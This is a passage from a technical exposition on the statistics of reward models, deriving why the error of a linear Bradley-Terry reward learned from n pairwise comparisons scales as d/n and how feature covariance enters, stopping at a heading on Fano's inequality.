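# The d/n lower bound on learning a reward model from pairwise comparisons, and the role of feature covariance

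## What does a reward model estimate from pairwise comparisons?

A reward model is a function, learned from human choices, that scores a response to a prompt. Developers of language models train one because it is hard to write a formula for what they want from an answer, but a person who sees two answers can usually say which is better. They show annotators a prompt and two responses, record the choice, and fit a function whose scores agree with the choices as well as possible. Reward models are mostly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers then train the language model further to produce responses with high scores.

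Comparisons cost money and annotators are inconsistent, so it matters how accurate a reward model can be after n comparisons. Statisticians have a fairly complete answer for the simplest useful class of reward models, in which the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The squared error shrinks like d/n, and no fitting method can guarantee a better rate. Stating this precisely requires a model of how people choose and a measure of error that suits it.

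### Features instead of separate scores

Each data point consists of a prompt, two responses and a choice between them. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard method, in which a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, takes the prompt and one response and outputs a number at the final token. Training adjusts the network so that the preferred response tends to get the higher number. The choices usually come from human annotators, a language model with a carefully written prompt, or a mixture of the two. The source of the choices determines whose preferences the scores reflect but doesn't change the statistics.

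People have long used comparisons to rank chess players and sports teams. Each competitor has one unknown number, its strength, and competes often enough for people to estimate that number from the results. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with reward modelling. In the chatbot arena, where people vote between answers from competing language models, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes on the order of N log N. Even perfect scores for every response in the dataset would give no information about the next response the language model writes.

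The way out is to describe each prompt and response by a feature vector φ, a list of d known numbers, and to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a)

Here s is the prompt, a is the response, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The same d weights apply to every prompt and response, so a comparison on one prompt also gives information about responses to others. The reward parameter θ* is the unknown weight vector that generates the choices, and the data are used to estimate it.

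*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) takes φ from a language model with its last layer removed. That layer normally turns an internal vector of a few thousand numbers into a prediction of the next token. If a developer replaces it with a layer that has one weight per number, and trains only that new layer, the result is the linear reward above.

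Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. In InstructGPT, the OpenAI system their setup is based on, training also changed the features. Two reward models from July 2026 each match half of the assumption. The one in *OR Else* (2026) uses 2,048 fixed features from a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, but a small nonlinear network with about a million weights turns them into the score. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), the final layer is linear, but training also adjusts the transformer beneath it, so the features change. The linear theory describes both models only approximately, and nonlinear rewards need their own analysis, but in the linear case we can say exactly what the data determine.

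### From rewards to choices

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links rewards to choices. Write x for the feature difference, the feature vector of the first response minus that of the second. The model assumes that an annotator prefers the first response with probability

F(θ*·x), where F(t) = 1/(1+e^(-t)).

The function F rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at t = 0, so two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, and a response with a much higher reward is almost certain to be chosen. Swapping the two responses changes x to -x and the probability p to 1 - p.

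Suppose each response has d = 2 features, the number of its claims that a fact-checker confirms and its length in hundreds of words. Response A has three confirmed claims in 100 words, so φ = (3, 1). Response B has one confirmed claim in 200 words, so φ = (1, 2). Suppose also that θ* = (0.5, -0.2), so annotators like confirmed claims and mildly dislike length. A has reward 0.5·3 - 0.2·1 = 1.3 and B has reward 0.5·1 - 0.2·2 = 0.1. The feature difference is x = (2, -1) and the reward difference is θ*·x = 1.2. Since F(1.2) ≈ 0.77, about 77 in 100 annotators would pick A.

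In a second pair, both responses have the same number of confirmed claims and the first is 100 words longer. Then x = (0, 1) and the reward difference is -0.2. An annotator prefers the first response with probability F(-0.2) ≈ 0.45, so the answer is nearly random.

### Fitting the weights

Let yᵢ = 1 if the annotator preferred the first response in pair i, and yᵢ = 0 otherwise. If the choices are independent, the log-likelihood of a candidate θ, meaning the logarithm of the probability that θ assigns to all the observed choices together, is

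ℓ(θ) = sum over i = 1, …, n of [ yᵢ log F(θ·xᵢ) + (1 - yᵢ) log(1 - F(θ·xᵢ)) ].

The maximum likelihood estimator θ̂ is the allowed θ that maximises ℓ(θ). The Bradley-Terry loss in papers on reward models is −ℓ(θ), usually averaged over pairs, so training a reward model with fixed features means computing θ̂. This is logistic regression with feature differences as inputs and no intercept. Sun and colleagues trace this version of the Bradley-Terry model to a 1973 paper by Springall. Because ℓ is concave, any local maximum is also a global maximum, which makes θ̂ easy to compute. Its accuracy is limited by the information in the choices.

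Suppose the dataset contains only the two pairs above, and the annotators chose response A in the first and the shorter response in the second. At the true θ*, the log-likelihood is log 0.77 + log 0.55 ≈ -0.86. This is higher than at θ = 0, where every choice has probability 0.5 and the log-likelihood is 2 log 0.5 ≈ -1.39. But it rises to about -0.60 at 2θ* and is higher still at 3θ*. In both pairs the annotators chose the response that is more probable under θ*, and scaling θ* up makes those choices more probable. Without a limit on the length of θ, the estimate would therefore grow without bound.

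Theorists therefore assume a reward bound B on the length of θ and a feature bound L on the length of φ, so every reward difference lies between -2LB and 2LB. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that without a limit on the length of θ*, the worst-case error of every method diverges. For example, a reward difference of 10 gives a choice probability of 0.99995, and a difference of 20 gives one even closer to 1. No realistic number of annotators would be enough to tell these probabilities apart, although one reward difference is twice the other.

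### Only reward differences count

Adding 100 to every reward in the example raises A's score to 101.3 and B's to 100.1, but the difference is still 1.2, and annotators still pick A with probability 0.77. The log-likelihood of any dataset is also unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish the original rewards from the shifted ones. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, call two such sets of scores "statistically indistinguishable". If both responses in each pair answer the same prompt, as they usually do, one can add a different constant for every prompt without changing the likelihood. Such pairs therefore provide no basis for comparing answers to different prompts, except through any constraints that the assumption of shared weights imposes.

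Because pairwise comparisons do not determine the reward's additive constant, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recommends either normalising the reward, which fixes the constant by convention, or interpreting rewards only relative to one another. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* reports reward differences for each configuration for the same reason.

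Comparisons can determine the scale of the reward because the Bradley-Terry model fixes the amount of noise in a choice. Doubling θ* in the example raises the probability of choosing A from 0.77 to 0.92, a change that could be detected with enough annotators. Some versions of the model use F(θ*·x/σ), where σ is the noise level. If σ were unknown, the data would determine only the ratio θ*/σ.

In the linear model, the undetectable part of θ* lies along the directions v with v·xᵢ = 0 for all pairs in the data. The simplest example is a feature that takes the same value for both responses in every pair, since its entry in x is always zero. The problem can also arise with good features if the pairs are poorly chosen. If the dataset contained only copies of the first pair, with x = (2, -1), then θ = (1.5, 1.8) would give the same reward difference of 1.2 as θ* = (0.5, -0.2), and we could not tell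 from the data whether annotators like or dislike long responses.

When each item has its own score and the comparisons connect all the items, the comparisons determine the scores up to a constant added to all of them. Requiring the scores to sum to zero fixes that constant. Zhu and colleagues impose the same requirement on the weights of general features, but there it may not make the weights unique, because the directions that the comparisons leave undetermined depend on which pairs are compared.

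### How to measure the error

An error in a direction that the data never touch should not count against an estimator, and an error in a direction that matters for many pairs should count a lot. The feature covariance Σ encodes this. It is the average over the n pairs of x times its transpose, a d-by-d matrix:

Σ = (1/n) · (x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)

We would normally subtract the mean of x before computing a covariance, but we don't here because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. Swapping them flips the sign of x, which changes the mean but not xxᵀ.

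The covariance-weighted error of an estimate θ̂ is

(θ̂-θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂-θ*) = average over i of ((θ̂-θ*)·xᵢ)².

The right-hand side is the mean squared error of the reward differences that θ̂ predicts for the pairs in the data. In the example with two pairs, Σ has first row (2, -1) and second row (-1, 1). The estimate (0.7, -0.2) is off by 0.2 in the weight on confirmed claims. It is off by 0.4 on the first reward difference and exact on the second, so its mean squared error is 0.08. The estimate (0.5, 0) is off by 0.2 in the weight on length. It is off by 0.2 on both differences, so its mean squared error is 0.04. The two estimates are equally far from θ*, but the second has half the mean squared error.

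Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, favour the covariance-weighted error because it yields rates that do not depend on the distribution of the data. Shah and colleagues give the more practical reason that it is the natural measure for predicting the outcome of a new comparison. That holds if the new comparison resembles the old ones. A small covariance-weighted error guarantees little for responses unlike any in the dataset.

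A fitted Bradley-Terry model estimates the sizes of the reward differences between responses as well as their order, and the d/n result concerns how well one can know those sizes. Sun and colleagues would object that measuring error in the sizes is too strict. They are right when a developer only wants the best of several responses, because that requires only the right order, which any increasing transformation of the reward preserves.

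### Telling parameters apart

Whether data can distinguish two candidate parameters depends on how much the choice distributions they imply differ. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this difference. For distributions P and Q, it is the average of the log-likelihood ratio log(P/Q) when the data come from P. It is zero if P and Q are the same, and for independent comparisons the total divergence is the sum of the divergences for each comparison.

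Compare θ* with θ = 0 in the example. On the first pair θ* gives A a probability of 0.77 and θ = 0 gives it 0.5, so the KL divergence is

0.77 log(0.77/0.5) + 0.23 log(0.23/0.5) ≈ 0.15.

After 20 independent choices on the first pair, the log-likelihood of θ* exceeds that of 0 by about 3 on average. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 20, which is enough to be fairly confident in favoring θ* over 0. On the second pair, the probabilities are 0.45 under θ* and 0.5 under 0, so the KL divergence per choice is only about 0.005, and the same separation takes some 600 choices. Each choice takes one annotator judgement on either pair, and the pairs differ only in x. This suggests that how precisely we can estimate θ* depends on the feature covariance as well as the number of comparisons. Both enter the information matrix, the standard measure of how sharply data determine a parameter.

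### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the d/n result

It makes no sense to ask for the estimator with the smallest error at one particular θ*. The rule "always answer 0" ignores the data and is perfect if θ* happens to be 0. Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, set out the usual remedy: fix the estimator first, then judge it at the true parameter that is worst for it. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case expected error that any estimator can reach in this way:

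minimax risk = minimum over estimators θ̂ of the maximum over allowed θ* of E[(θ̂-θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂-θ*)].

The pairs, and hence Σ, stay fixed throughout. The expectation E averages over the annotators' choices, the only random element.

An upper bound on the minimax risk is a worst-case error that some estimator is guaranteed not to exceed. To prove one, it is enough to analyse a single estimator, usually maximum likelihood. A lower bound is a worst-case error that no estimator can beat, so its proof has to cover every function of the data, including estimators that nobody has thought of and ones that no computer could run. Such proofs use parameters that are far apart in error but generate choices with a small KL divergence between their distributions, so any estimator must confuse some of them.

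Someone planning to collect data can use an upper bound of d/n to calculate a number of comparisons that is enough. Fewer might also be enough, since a better method or a better proof might exist. Only a lower bound can rule that out, and only for the worst θ*. Yao and colleagues show, for instance, that if only k of the d weights are nonzero, the best rate falls to (k/n) log(d/k), well below d/n when k is small.

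The result can now go into one sentence. *If n is large enough and Σ is invertible, then for every estimator there is an allowed θ* at which the expected covariance-weighted error is at least c·d/n, where c is a positive constant that does not depend on n, d or Σ.*

The bound needs the condition on n because an estimator that always outputs 0 has an error of at most 4L²B² for any n, and this can be less than d/n when n is small. If Σ is not invertible, d is replaced by the rank of Σ, which is the number of independent directions that the pairs cover.

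### Where the result comes from

The bound comes from work on ranking separate items, the special case where each item has its own feature and x has one entry equal to 1, one equal to -1, and zeros elsewhere. Negahban and colleagues proved in 2012 that, for pairs chosen at random, the relative error in the items' scores is at least a constant divided by the square root of the number of comparisons per item. The squared relative error is therefore at least a constant times the number of items divided by the total number of comparisons, which is d/n in the present notation. Their algorithm, which scores items by a random walk from losers to winners, came within a logarithmic factor of the bound.

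In 2014, Hajek and colleagues removed the restriction to random pairs. Their lower bound holds for any assignment of items to annotators, and for rankings of more than two items, because they compare every estimator with an oracle that is given the annotators' hidden valuations. They also showed that maximum likelihood with random assignment comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound. But the bound depends only on how often each item appears. Shah and colleagues point out that it therefore does not account for the case where the items fall into two groups that are never compared with each other, so that no amount of data can relate the scores of one group to those of the other.

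Shah and colleagues closed the logarithmic gap. They measured error with the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph, which is Σ for separate items, and proved a lower bound of order d/n and an upper bound of the same order for maximum likelihood. In this measure, the rate is the same for every connected comparison graph.

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues extended the result to reward models by letting φ be an arbitrary vector. They proved the upper bound for maximum likelihood in this setting and cited Shah and colleagues' argument for the lower bound. That argument carries over because the Bradley-Terry probabilities depend on the features only through the reward differences θ·x, and the mean square of these differences depends on the features only through Σ.

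## Why do sample size and feature covariance enter as a product?

In the linear Bradley-Terry model, the benefits of more comparisons and of larger feature differences both follow from the second derivative of the log-likelihood.

### The information matrix

Take one pair and write t = θ·x for its reward difference. The derivative of F is F'(t) = F(t)(1 - F(t)), so log F(t) has derivative 1 - F(t) and log(1 - F(t)) has derivative -F(t). Whichever choice the annotator made, the derivative is therefore y - F(t). Summing over pairs gives the gradient

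∇ℓ(θ) = sum over i of (yᵢ - F(θ·xᵢ)) xᵢ.

Each pair pushes the estimate along its own x, by an amount equal to the gap between the actual choice and the probability that θ assigned to it. If we differentiate again, yᵢ drops out. Minus the second derivative is

J(θ) = sum over i of F'(θ·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

This is the information matrix, or Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. Where the curvature is large, a small change in θ makes the observed choices much less probable, so the data determine θ precisely. In many models the curvature depends on the outcomes, so statisticians have to average over them. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't need this averaging. A developer with a rough guess at θ can therefore compute the information in a planned set of pairs before paying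 for any annotations.

F' is a probability times its complement, so it never exceeds 1/4, and it equals 1/4 only at t = 0. For any direction v,

vᵀJ(θ)v = sum over i of F'(θ·xᵢ)(v·xᵢ)² ≤ (1/4) · sum over i of (v·xᵢ)² = (n/4) vᵀΣv.

The inequality holds in every direction, which is usually written J(θ) ≤ nΣ/4. In the earlier example with two pairs, nΣ/4 has rows (1, -0.5) and (-0.5, 0.5), while J(θ*) has rows (0.71, -0.36) and (-0.36, 0.43). The difference comes almost entirely from the first pair, where annotators agree 77% of the time.

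At θ = 0 the two matrices are equal, and *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) uses this case to connect choices with ordinary linear regression. If annotators could report the reward difference θ·x as a number, with normal noise of variance s², the information matrix would be nΣ/s², which equals nΣ/4 when s = 2. So a choice between two equally good responses gives as much information about θ as a numerical report with a noise standard deviation of 2. Shah and colleagues prove that numerical scores and choices lead to the same rate, with different constants, so the d/n rate is not a result of asking for binary answers.

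### What each pair contributes

The factor n in nΣ cancels the 1/n in the definition of Σ, which leaves the plain sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the pairs. In direction v the sum is

n·vᵀΣv = (v·x₁)² + (v·x₂)² + … + (v·xₙ)².

This is why the number of pairs n and their feature covariance Σ enter as a product. A thousand pairs with covariance Σ and four thousand pairs with covariance Σ/4 have the same nΣ. Doubling v·x in every pair quadruples vᵀΣv, so it increases nΣ along direction v as much as collecting four times as many pairs.

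The same matrix, J, also approximates the KL divergences in the earlier example. If θ changes by a small amount h, the KL divergence between the distributions of choices before and after the change is about ½·hᵀJh. Between θ = 0 and θ*, this gives ½·¼·1.2² = 0.18 for the first pair (the exact value is 0.15) and ½·¼·0.2² = 0.005 for the second, which is correct to three decimals.

The exchange between more pairs and more varied pairs is exact for nΣ, but for J(θ) it works only while reward differences stay small. Stretching x usually stretches θ*·x too, and F' falls as the choice becomes predictable:

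| Reward difference | Probability of the better response | F' | Comparisons that match one at difference 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 38 |

The last column compares pairs with the same x. At a reward difference of 5, annotators pick the better response 993 times in 1,000, and each of those choices moves the gradient by only 0.0067 times x. Nearly all the information comes from the times they pick the worse response, about once in 150 choices. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare such a pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player.

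F' is a scalar that multiplies the whole matrix xxᵀ, so a lopsided pair is uninformative in every direction. Suppose one response has many more confirmed claims and is also somewhat longer. Annotators will almost always choose it because of the claims, so their choices will give hardly any information about the weight on length, even if that weight is unknown.

The bounds on θ and φ limit how bad this can get. They keep F' at or above the curvature constant γ = F'(2LB), and

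γnΣ ≤ J(θ) ≤ nΣ/4.

The information matrix is thus nΣ up to a factor between γ and 1/4. That range is narrow when rewards are moderate and very wide when they are not. With 2LB = 5, for instance, γ is 0.0066. (Shah and colleagues quote a curvature of 0.25 for their bound B = 1, but this is the value at a difference of 0. Their bound allows differences of up to 2, where F' is about 0.105.)

### Two features and 10,000 comparisons

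Suppose again that the features are the number of confirmed claims and the length in hundreds of words. In each of n = 10,000 pairs, one response has one more confirmed claim than the other, and the lengths differ by ten words. In half of the pairs, the longer response has more confirmed claims. Then x = (±1, ±0.1) and Σ = diag(1, 0.01). Suppose θ* is close to 0, so that annotators are nearly indifferent and J = nΣ/4 = diag(2500, 25).

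For large n, the maximum likelihood estimator is approximately normal with mean θ* and covariance matrix J⁻¹, a standard result that Shen and colleagues also rely on. The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal of J⁻¹:

| | Weight on claims | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared feature difference | 1 | 0.01 |
| Information | 2,500 | 25 |
| Standard error | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Expected squared error | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
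| Contribution to the covariance-weighted error | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

The expected covariance-weighted error is 0.0008, which is 4d/n with d = 2. The plain squared error, the squared distance between θ̂ and θ*, is 0.0404, and 99% of it comes from the weight on length. To estimate that weight as precisely as the weight on claims, we would need 100 times the data, or a million comparisons. We could also get that precision from 10,000 comparisons by pairing responses that differ by 100 words instead of ten, which gives the length difference 100 times the variance.

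The covariance-weighted error counts the two weights equally because it measures error only on pairs like those in the data. In those pairs the lengths differ by ten words, so a standard error of 0.2 in the weight changes the predicted reward difference by only 0.02. For two responses that are 500 words apart, the same standard error changes it by 1.0, enough to turn an even choice into a 73% preference. A language model trained to score well on this reward might drift towards much longer responses. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four possible responses in which a policy built on the maximum likelihood estimate fails for a related reason.

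Near θ* = 0, the plain squared error is 4/n times the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of Σ, which here is 4·(1 + 100)/10,000. Some methods for choosing pairs minimise this sum. For separate items, Shah and colleagues prove bounds on the plain squared error that also depend on eigenvalues, in this case those of the comparison graph's Laplacian. Their upper bound is d/n divided by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, up to constants.

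### Changing variables to remove the covariance

In the example, the imbalance between the weights comes partly from the choice of units. If we measure length in tens of words, the length entry of x becomes ±1 and the weight on length shrinks to a tenth. Its standard error therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Annotators see the same responses and make the same choices as before. The plain squared error falls from 0.0404 to 0.0008, while the covariance-weighted error stays at 0.0008.

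We can do this for any invertible Σ, including one with correlated features. Let Σ^(1/2) be the symmetric positive definite matrix whose square is Σ, and define

u = Σ^(1/2)θ and zᵢ = Σ^(-1/2)xᵢ.

Then u·zᵢ = θ·xᵢ, so every choice has the same probability as before. The average of zᵢzᵢᵀ is Σ^(-1/2)ΣΣ^(-1/2), the identity matrix, so the new features are uncorrelated and all have mean square 1. The covariance-weighted error becomes

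(θ̂-θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂-θ*) = |û-u*|²,

the plain squared error in u. Any estimator of θ gives an estimator of u and the other way round, so the two problems have the same minimax risk.

Σ no longer appears in either the information or the error. At u* = 0 the information matrix is n/4 times the identity, so the estimate of each of the d coordinates has a variance of about 4/n. For other allowed parameters, the variance lies between 4/n and 1/(γn). In both cases the variance is of order 1/n, so the squared errors of the d coordinates add up to order d/n. The result is the same whether the original Σ was diag(1, 0.01) or diag(1, 0.000001).

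The covariance still matters only through the reward bound. This bound limits θ to norm at most B, so in the new variables Σ^(-1/2)u has norm at most B. The allowed values of u form an ellipsoid that is thin in the directions where the features vary little. In the example with B = 1, the second coordinate of u is a tenth of the weight on length, so it lies between -0.1 and 0.1. With n = 100 comparisons, its standard error would be 0.2, as wide as the whole range. Ignoring the data and guessing 0 would be better, since the squared error would be at most 0.01 instead of about 0.04.

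The sample size needed for the d/n lower bound to hold therefore depends on Σ. Shah and colleagues require n to be at least a constant times the sum of the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ, divided by B². In the example, that is a constant times 101. A direction with very little variance leaves the d/n rate unchanged but can greatly increase the number of comparisons needed for the bound to apply.

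### Directions with no variance and the role of λ

If vᵀΣv = 0, then v·xᵢ = 0 in every pair, and the information in direction v is zero however large n is. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose feature vectors are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every feature difference is (0, 1) or (0, -1), so Σ = diag(0, 1), and any weight on the first feature fits the choices equally well. Σ^(-1/2) doesn't exist, but the change of variables still works within the subspace spanned by the feature differences. Here that subspace is one-dimensional, so the dimension drops from d = 2 to the rank of Σ, which is 1.

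The missing weight affects the reward of each response but not the difference between the two rewards. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector from all feature vectors before judging how well the data cover a response. With (1, 0) as the reference, (1, 1) becomes (0, 1), a direction the data cover completely. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

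A standard repair for a Σ that can't be inverted is to replace it with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. This adds λ to every eigenvalue, so none is zero. Zhu and colleagues use it only to measure the error and leave the estimator alone. They show that with probability at least 1 - δ, the squared error weighted by Σ + λI is at most a constant times

(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB².

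The λB² term lets the bound cover directions without data. The comparisons don't limit the error in those directions, but θ̂ and θ* both have length at most B, so they are at most 2B apart. One can set λ = 0 if Σ is invertible, or if the allowed parameters have no component in the directions without variance, as with separate items whose scores sum to zero and whose comparison graph is connected. Otherwise, Zhu and colleagues recommend a λ that makes the two terms in the bound equal. This λ shrinks like 1/n, so the bound keeps its rate.

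In practice λ more often appears in the fitting itself. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of θ from the log-likelihood before maximising it. Write the penalty as (μ/2)|θ|², with a separate letter because its scale is different. It adds μI to the information matrix, and near θ = 0

J + μI = (n/4)(Σ + (4μ/n)I),

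so a penalty of μ corresponds to λ = 4μ/n and matters less as the data grow. Shen and colleagues describe the Bayesian version, in which a normal prior with variance σ² for each weight adds I/σ² to the information matrix. A penalty of μ thus amounts to a prior belief that each weight is around 0, give or take 1/√μ.

In the two-feature example, a penalty of μ = 25 corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.2. The weight on claims has an information of 2,500, so its estimate barely changes. The weight on length has an information of 25, equal to the penalty, so its estimate is pulled halfway to zero. This halves the standard error to 0.1 but adds a bias of half the true weight. If the true weight on length is 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125, less than a third of the 0.04 without a penalty. If the true weight is 1, the mean squared error is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, more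 than six times the error without a penalty.

### The Cramér-Rao bound

The information matrix also seems to offer a quick proof of the d/n lower bound. An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated datasets equals θ* for every possible θ*. The Cramér-Rao bound, named after the statisticians Harald Cramér and C. R. Rao, states that the covariance matrix of an unbiased estimator is at least J(θ*)⁻¹ in every direction. Since J(θ*) ≤ nΣ/4, its inverse is at least (4/n)Σ⁻¹. Weighting by Σ and taking the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) gives

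E[(θ̂-θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂-θ*)] ≥ trace(Σ · (4/n)Σ⁻¹) = 4d/n.

The three-line Cramér-Rao argument covers only unbiased estimators, so it does not prove the minimax bound, which applies to all estimators. For unbiased estimators, it gives an explicit constant and holds at every θ*, not only the worst one. Biased estimators can beat the Cramér-Rao bound. The penalised estimator above does so whenever the true weight on length is small, and the rule "always answer 0" does so at θ* = 0.

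The Cramér-Rao bound for unbiased estimators does not apply to any estimator of these reward models, because no unbiased estimator of θ* exists. Suppose there is one feature and x = 1 in every pair, so the data are n independent choices with the same probability p = F(θ*). Kolmogorov proved that a function of p has an unbiased estimator only if it is a polynomial of degree at most n, as Lengyel recalls in *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter*. But θ* = log(p/(1-p)), which is not a polynomial. With more features, the expected value of any estimator is a finite sum of products of the choice probabilities, and no such sum equals θ throughout a region.

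Using almost unbiased estimators does not fix the argument. *The Price of Bias Reduction when there is no Unbiased Estimate* (Doss and Sethuraman, 1989) shows that when no unbiased estimator exists, any sequence of estimators whose biases tend to 0 has variances that tend to infinity. For a fixed set of comparisons, some bias is unavoidable, and trying to remove all of it makes the variance grow without bound.

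There is a version of the Cramér-Rao bound for biased estimators. With a single parameter and bias b(θ), it states that the mean squared error is at least

(1 + b'(θ))²/J(θ) + b(θ)².

An estimator that always answers 0 has bias -θ, so b' = -1 and the first term vanishes, but the second term is θ². This suggests why no estimator can do much better than 1/J everywhere. To keep the error below half of 1/J throughout an interval, b' has to stay below about -0.29, so the bias falls steadily across the interval. If the interval is wider than about five standard errors (treating J as constant), the squared bias at one end is more than half of 1/J. An estimator can beat 1/J near a favoured value, but if the range of allowed parameters is wide compared with 1/√J, it has a larger error elsewhere.

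A limit theorem makes this precise for all estimators, biased or not. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version for linear Bradley-Terry rewards when some of the labels come from a language model with an unknown bias. They take the worst case over true parameters within a distance R/√n of a fixed point, let n grow and then let R grow. In this limit, every estimator's worst-case loss is at least a weighted trace of the inverse information matrix, divided by n. Their weights reflect how each error affects the policy. With only human labels and Σ as the weight, the standard theorem of this kind gives 4d/n at θ* = 0. This is the same value as the Cramér-Rao bound, but it also applies to biased estimators.

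However, the theorem describes the limit as n goes to infinity, and a developer has a finite n. It doesn't specify how large n must be for the bound to hold even approximately, or how that size depends on d, B and Σ. A bound for finite n needs a direct argument from KL divergences.

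## How is the d/n lower bound proved?

The proof uses a finite set of allowed reward parameters, called candidates, that are far apart in covariance-weighted error but generate choices with nearly the same distribution. An estimator that was accurate at every candidate would identify which one generated the data, but the data contain too little information for that.

Two standard versions of this argument give the rate d/n. The papers on reward models use exponentially many candidates and Fano's inequality. Assouad's lemma replaces the search among many candidates with d separate tests of a sign, which makes the proof shorter and the constant about a hundred times larger. It gives the following result. *If Σ is invertible and n ≥ 16·tr(Σ⁻¹)/(9B²), then for every estimator θ̂ there is a reward parameter θ\* of length at most B with*

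E[(θ̂-θ\*)ᵀΣ(θ̂-θ\*)] ≥ 8d/(27n) ≈ 0.30·d/n.

Here tr(Σ⁻¹) is the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of Σ. Both versions start from the same bound on the KL divergence.

### How similar are the choices under two parameters?

Let A(t) = log(1+e^t), with natural logarithms throughout. Since log F(t) = t - A(t) and log(1-F(t)) = -A(t), a choice y on a pair with reward difference t has log-likelihood yt - A(t). The first derivative of A is F and the second is F'.

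Take one pair with feature difference x and two parameters θ and θ', and write t = θ·x and t' = θ'·x. If θ generates the choice, y has mean F(t), so the average log-likelihood ratio is

KL = F(t)(t - t') - A(t) + A(t') = A(t') - A(t) - A'(t)(t' - t).

This is the height of A at t' above its tangent line at t. By Taylor's theorem it equals ½A''(r)(t'-t)² for some r between t and t'. Since A'' = F' is never more than 1/4, the divergence is at most (t'-t)²/8. Independent comparisons add their divergences, so for the whole dataset

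KL(θ, θ') ≤ (1/8) · sum over i of ((θ-θ')·xᵢ)² = (n/8)(θ-θ')ᵀΣ(θ-θ').

The bound holds for any two parameters and doesn't involve the reward bound B. It is loose when the two parameters give reward differences that are far apart. For differences of 0 and 5 on a single pair, the bound is 3.13, while the exact divergence is 1.81 if the data come from the parameter with difference 0 and 0.65 if they come from the other. The looseness has little effect on the proof, which only compares parameters whose reward differences are close together on most pairs.

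The right-hand side contains the same weighted distance that measures the error. Fixing this distance between two candidates also limits how well n comparisons can distinguish them, whatever Σ is. The final bound therefore contains d and n but not Σ.

This bound equals the KL divergence for the numerical reports in the earlier comparison with linear regression when their noise has a standard deviation of 2. So, as measured by KL divergence, choices never distinguish two parameters better than those reports do.

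### Why two candidates are not enough

With two candidates at weighted distance s, the KL divergence is at most ns²/8. The candidates are hard to tell apart only if this bound is small, so s² can be at most a small multiple of 1/n. The resulting lower bound is of order 1/n, without the factor d.

The factor of d comes from using more candidate parameters. Identifying one of M equally likely candidates takes log M units of information. If M grows exponentially with d, then log M grows in proportion to d, and so can the KL divergence between candidates before anyone can reliably identify the true one. The squared distance between candidates can then be of order d/n. This argument requires exponentially many parameters that are all far from one another, which error-correcting codes provide.

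### Candidates from binary vectors

The Gilbert-Varshamov lemma, from work on codes by Gilbert in 1952 and Varshamov in 1957, states that for d ≥ 8 there are at least 2^(d/8) binary vectors of length d such that any two differ in at least d/8 places. For d = 32, this gives at least 16 vectors, any two of which differ in at least four places.

To prove it, we pick binary vectors one at a time, each differing from all earlier picks in at least d/8 places, until no such vector is left. Every binary vector then differs from some pick in fewer than d/8 places. The fraction of binary vectors that close to a given pick is the probability of getting fewer than d/8 heads in d tosses of a fair coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such probabilities, this is at most e^(-9d/32). Covering every binary vector therefore takes at least e^(9d/32) picks, which is about 2^(0.41d) and well above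 2^(d/8).

We now have to turn binary vectors into reward parameters. Write Σ = UDUᵀ, where the columns of U are orthonormal eigenvectors and D is the diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues κ₁, …, κ_d. For each binary vector z in the code, define the candidate

θ_z = (δ/√d) · U D^(-1/2) z,

where δ > 0 sets the scale. The factor D^(-1/2) stretches the code in directions where the features vary little, as in the change of variables that removed Σ from the problem earlier. For two candidates,

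(θ_z-θ_z')ᵀΣ(θ_z-θ_z') = (δ²/d)·|z-z'|² = (δ²/d) · (number of places where z and z' differ).

Any two candidates differ in at least d/8 and at most d places, so the squared distance between them is between δ²/8 and δ². By the KL bound, their divergence is at most nδ²/8.

### Fano's inequality

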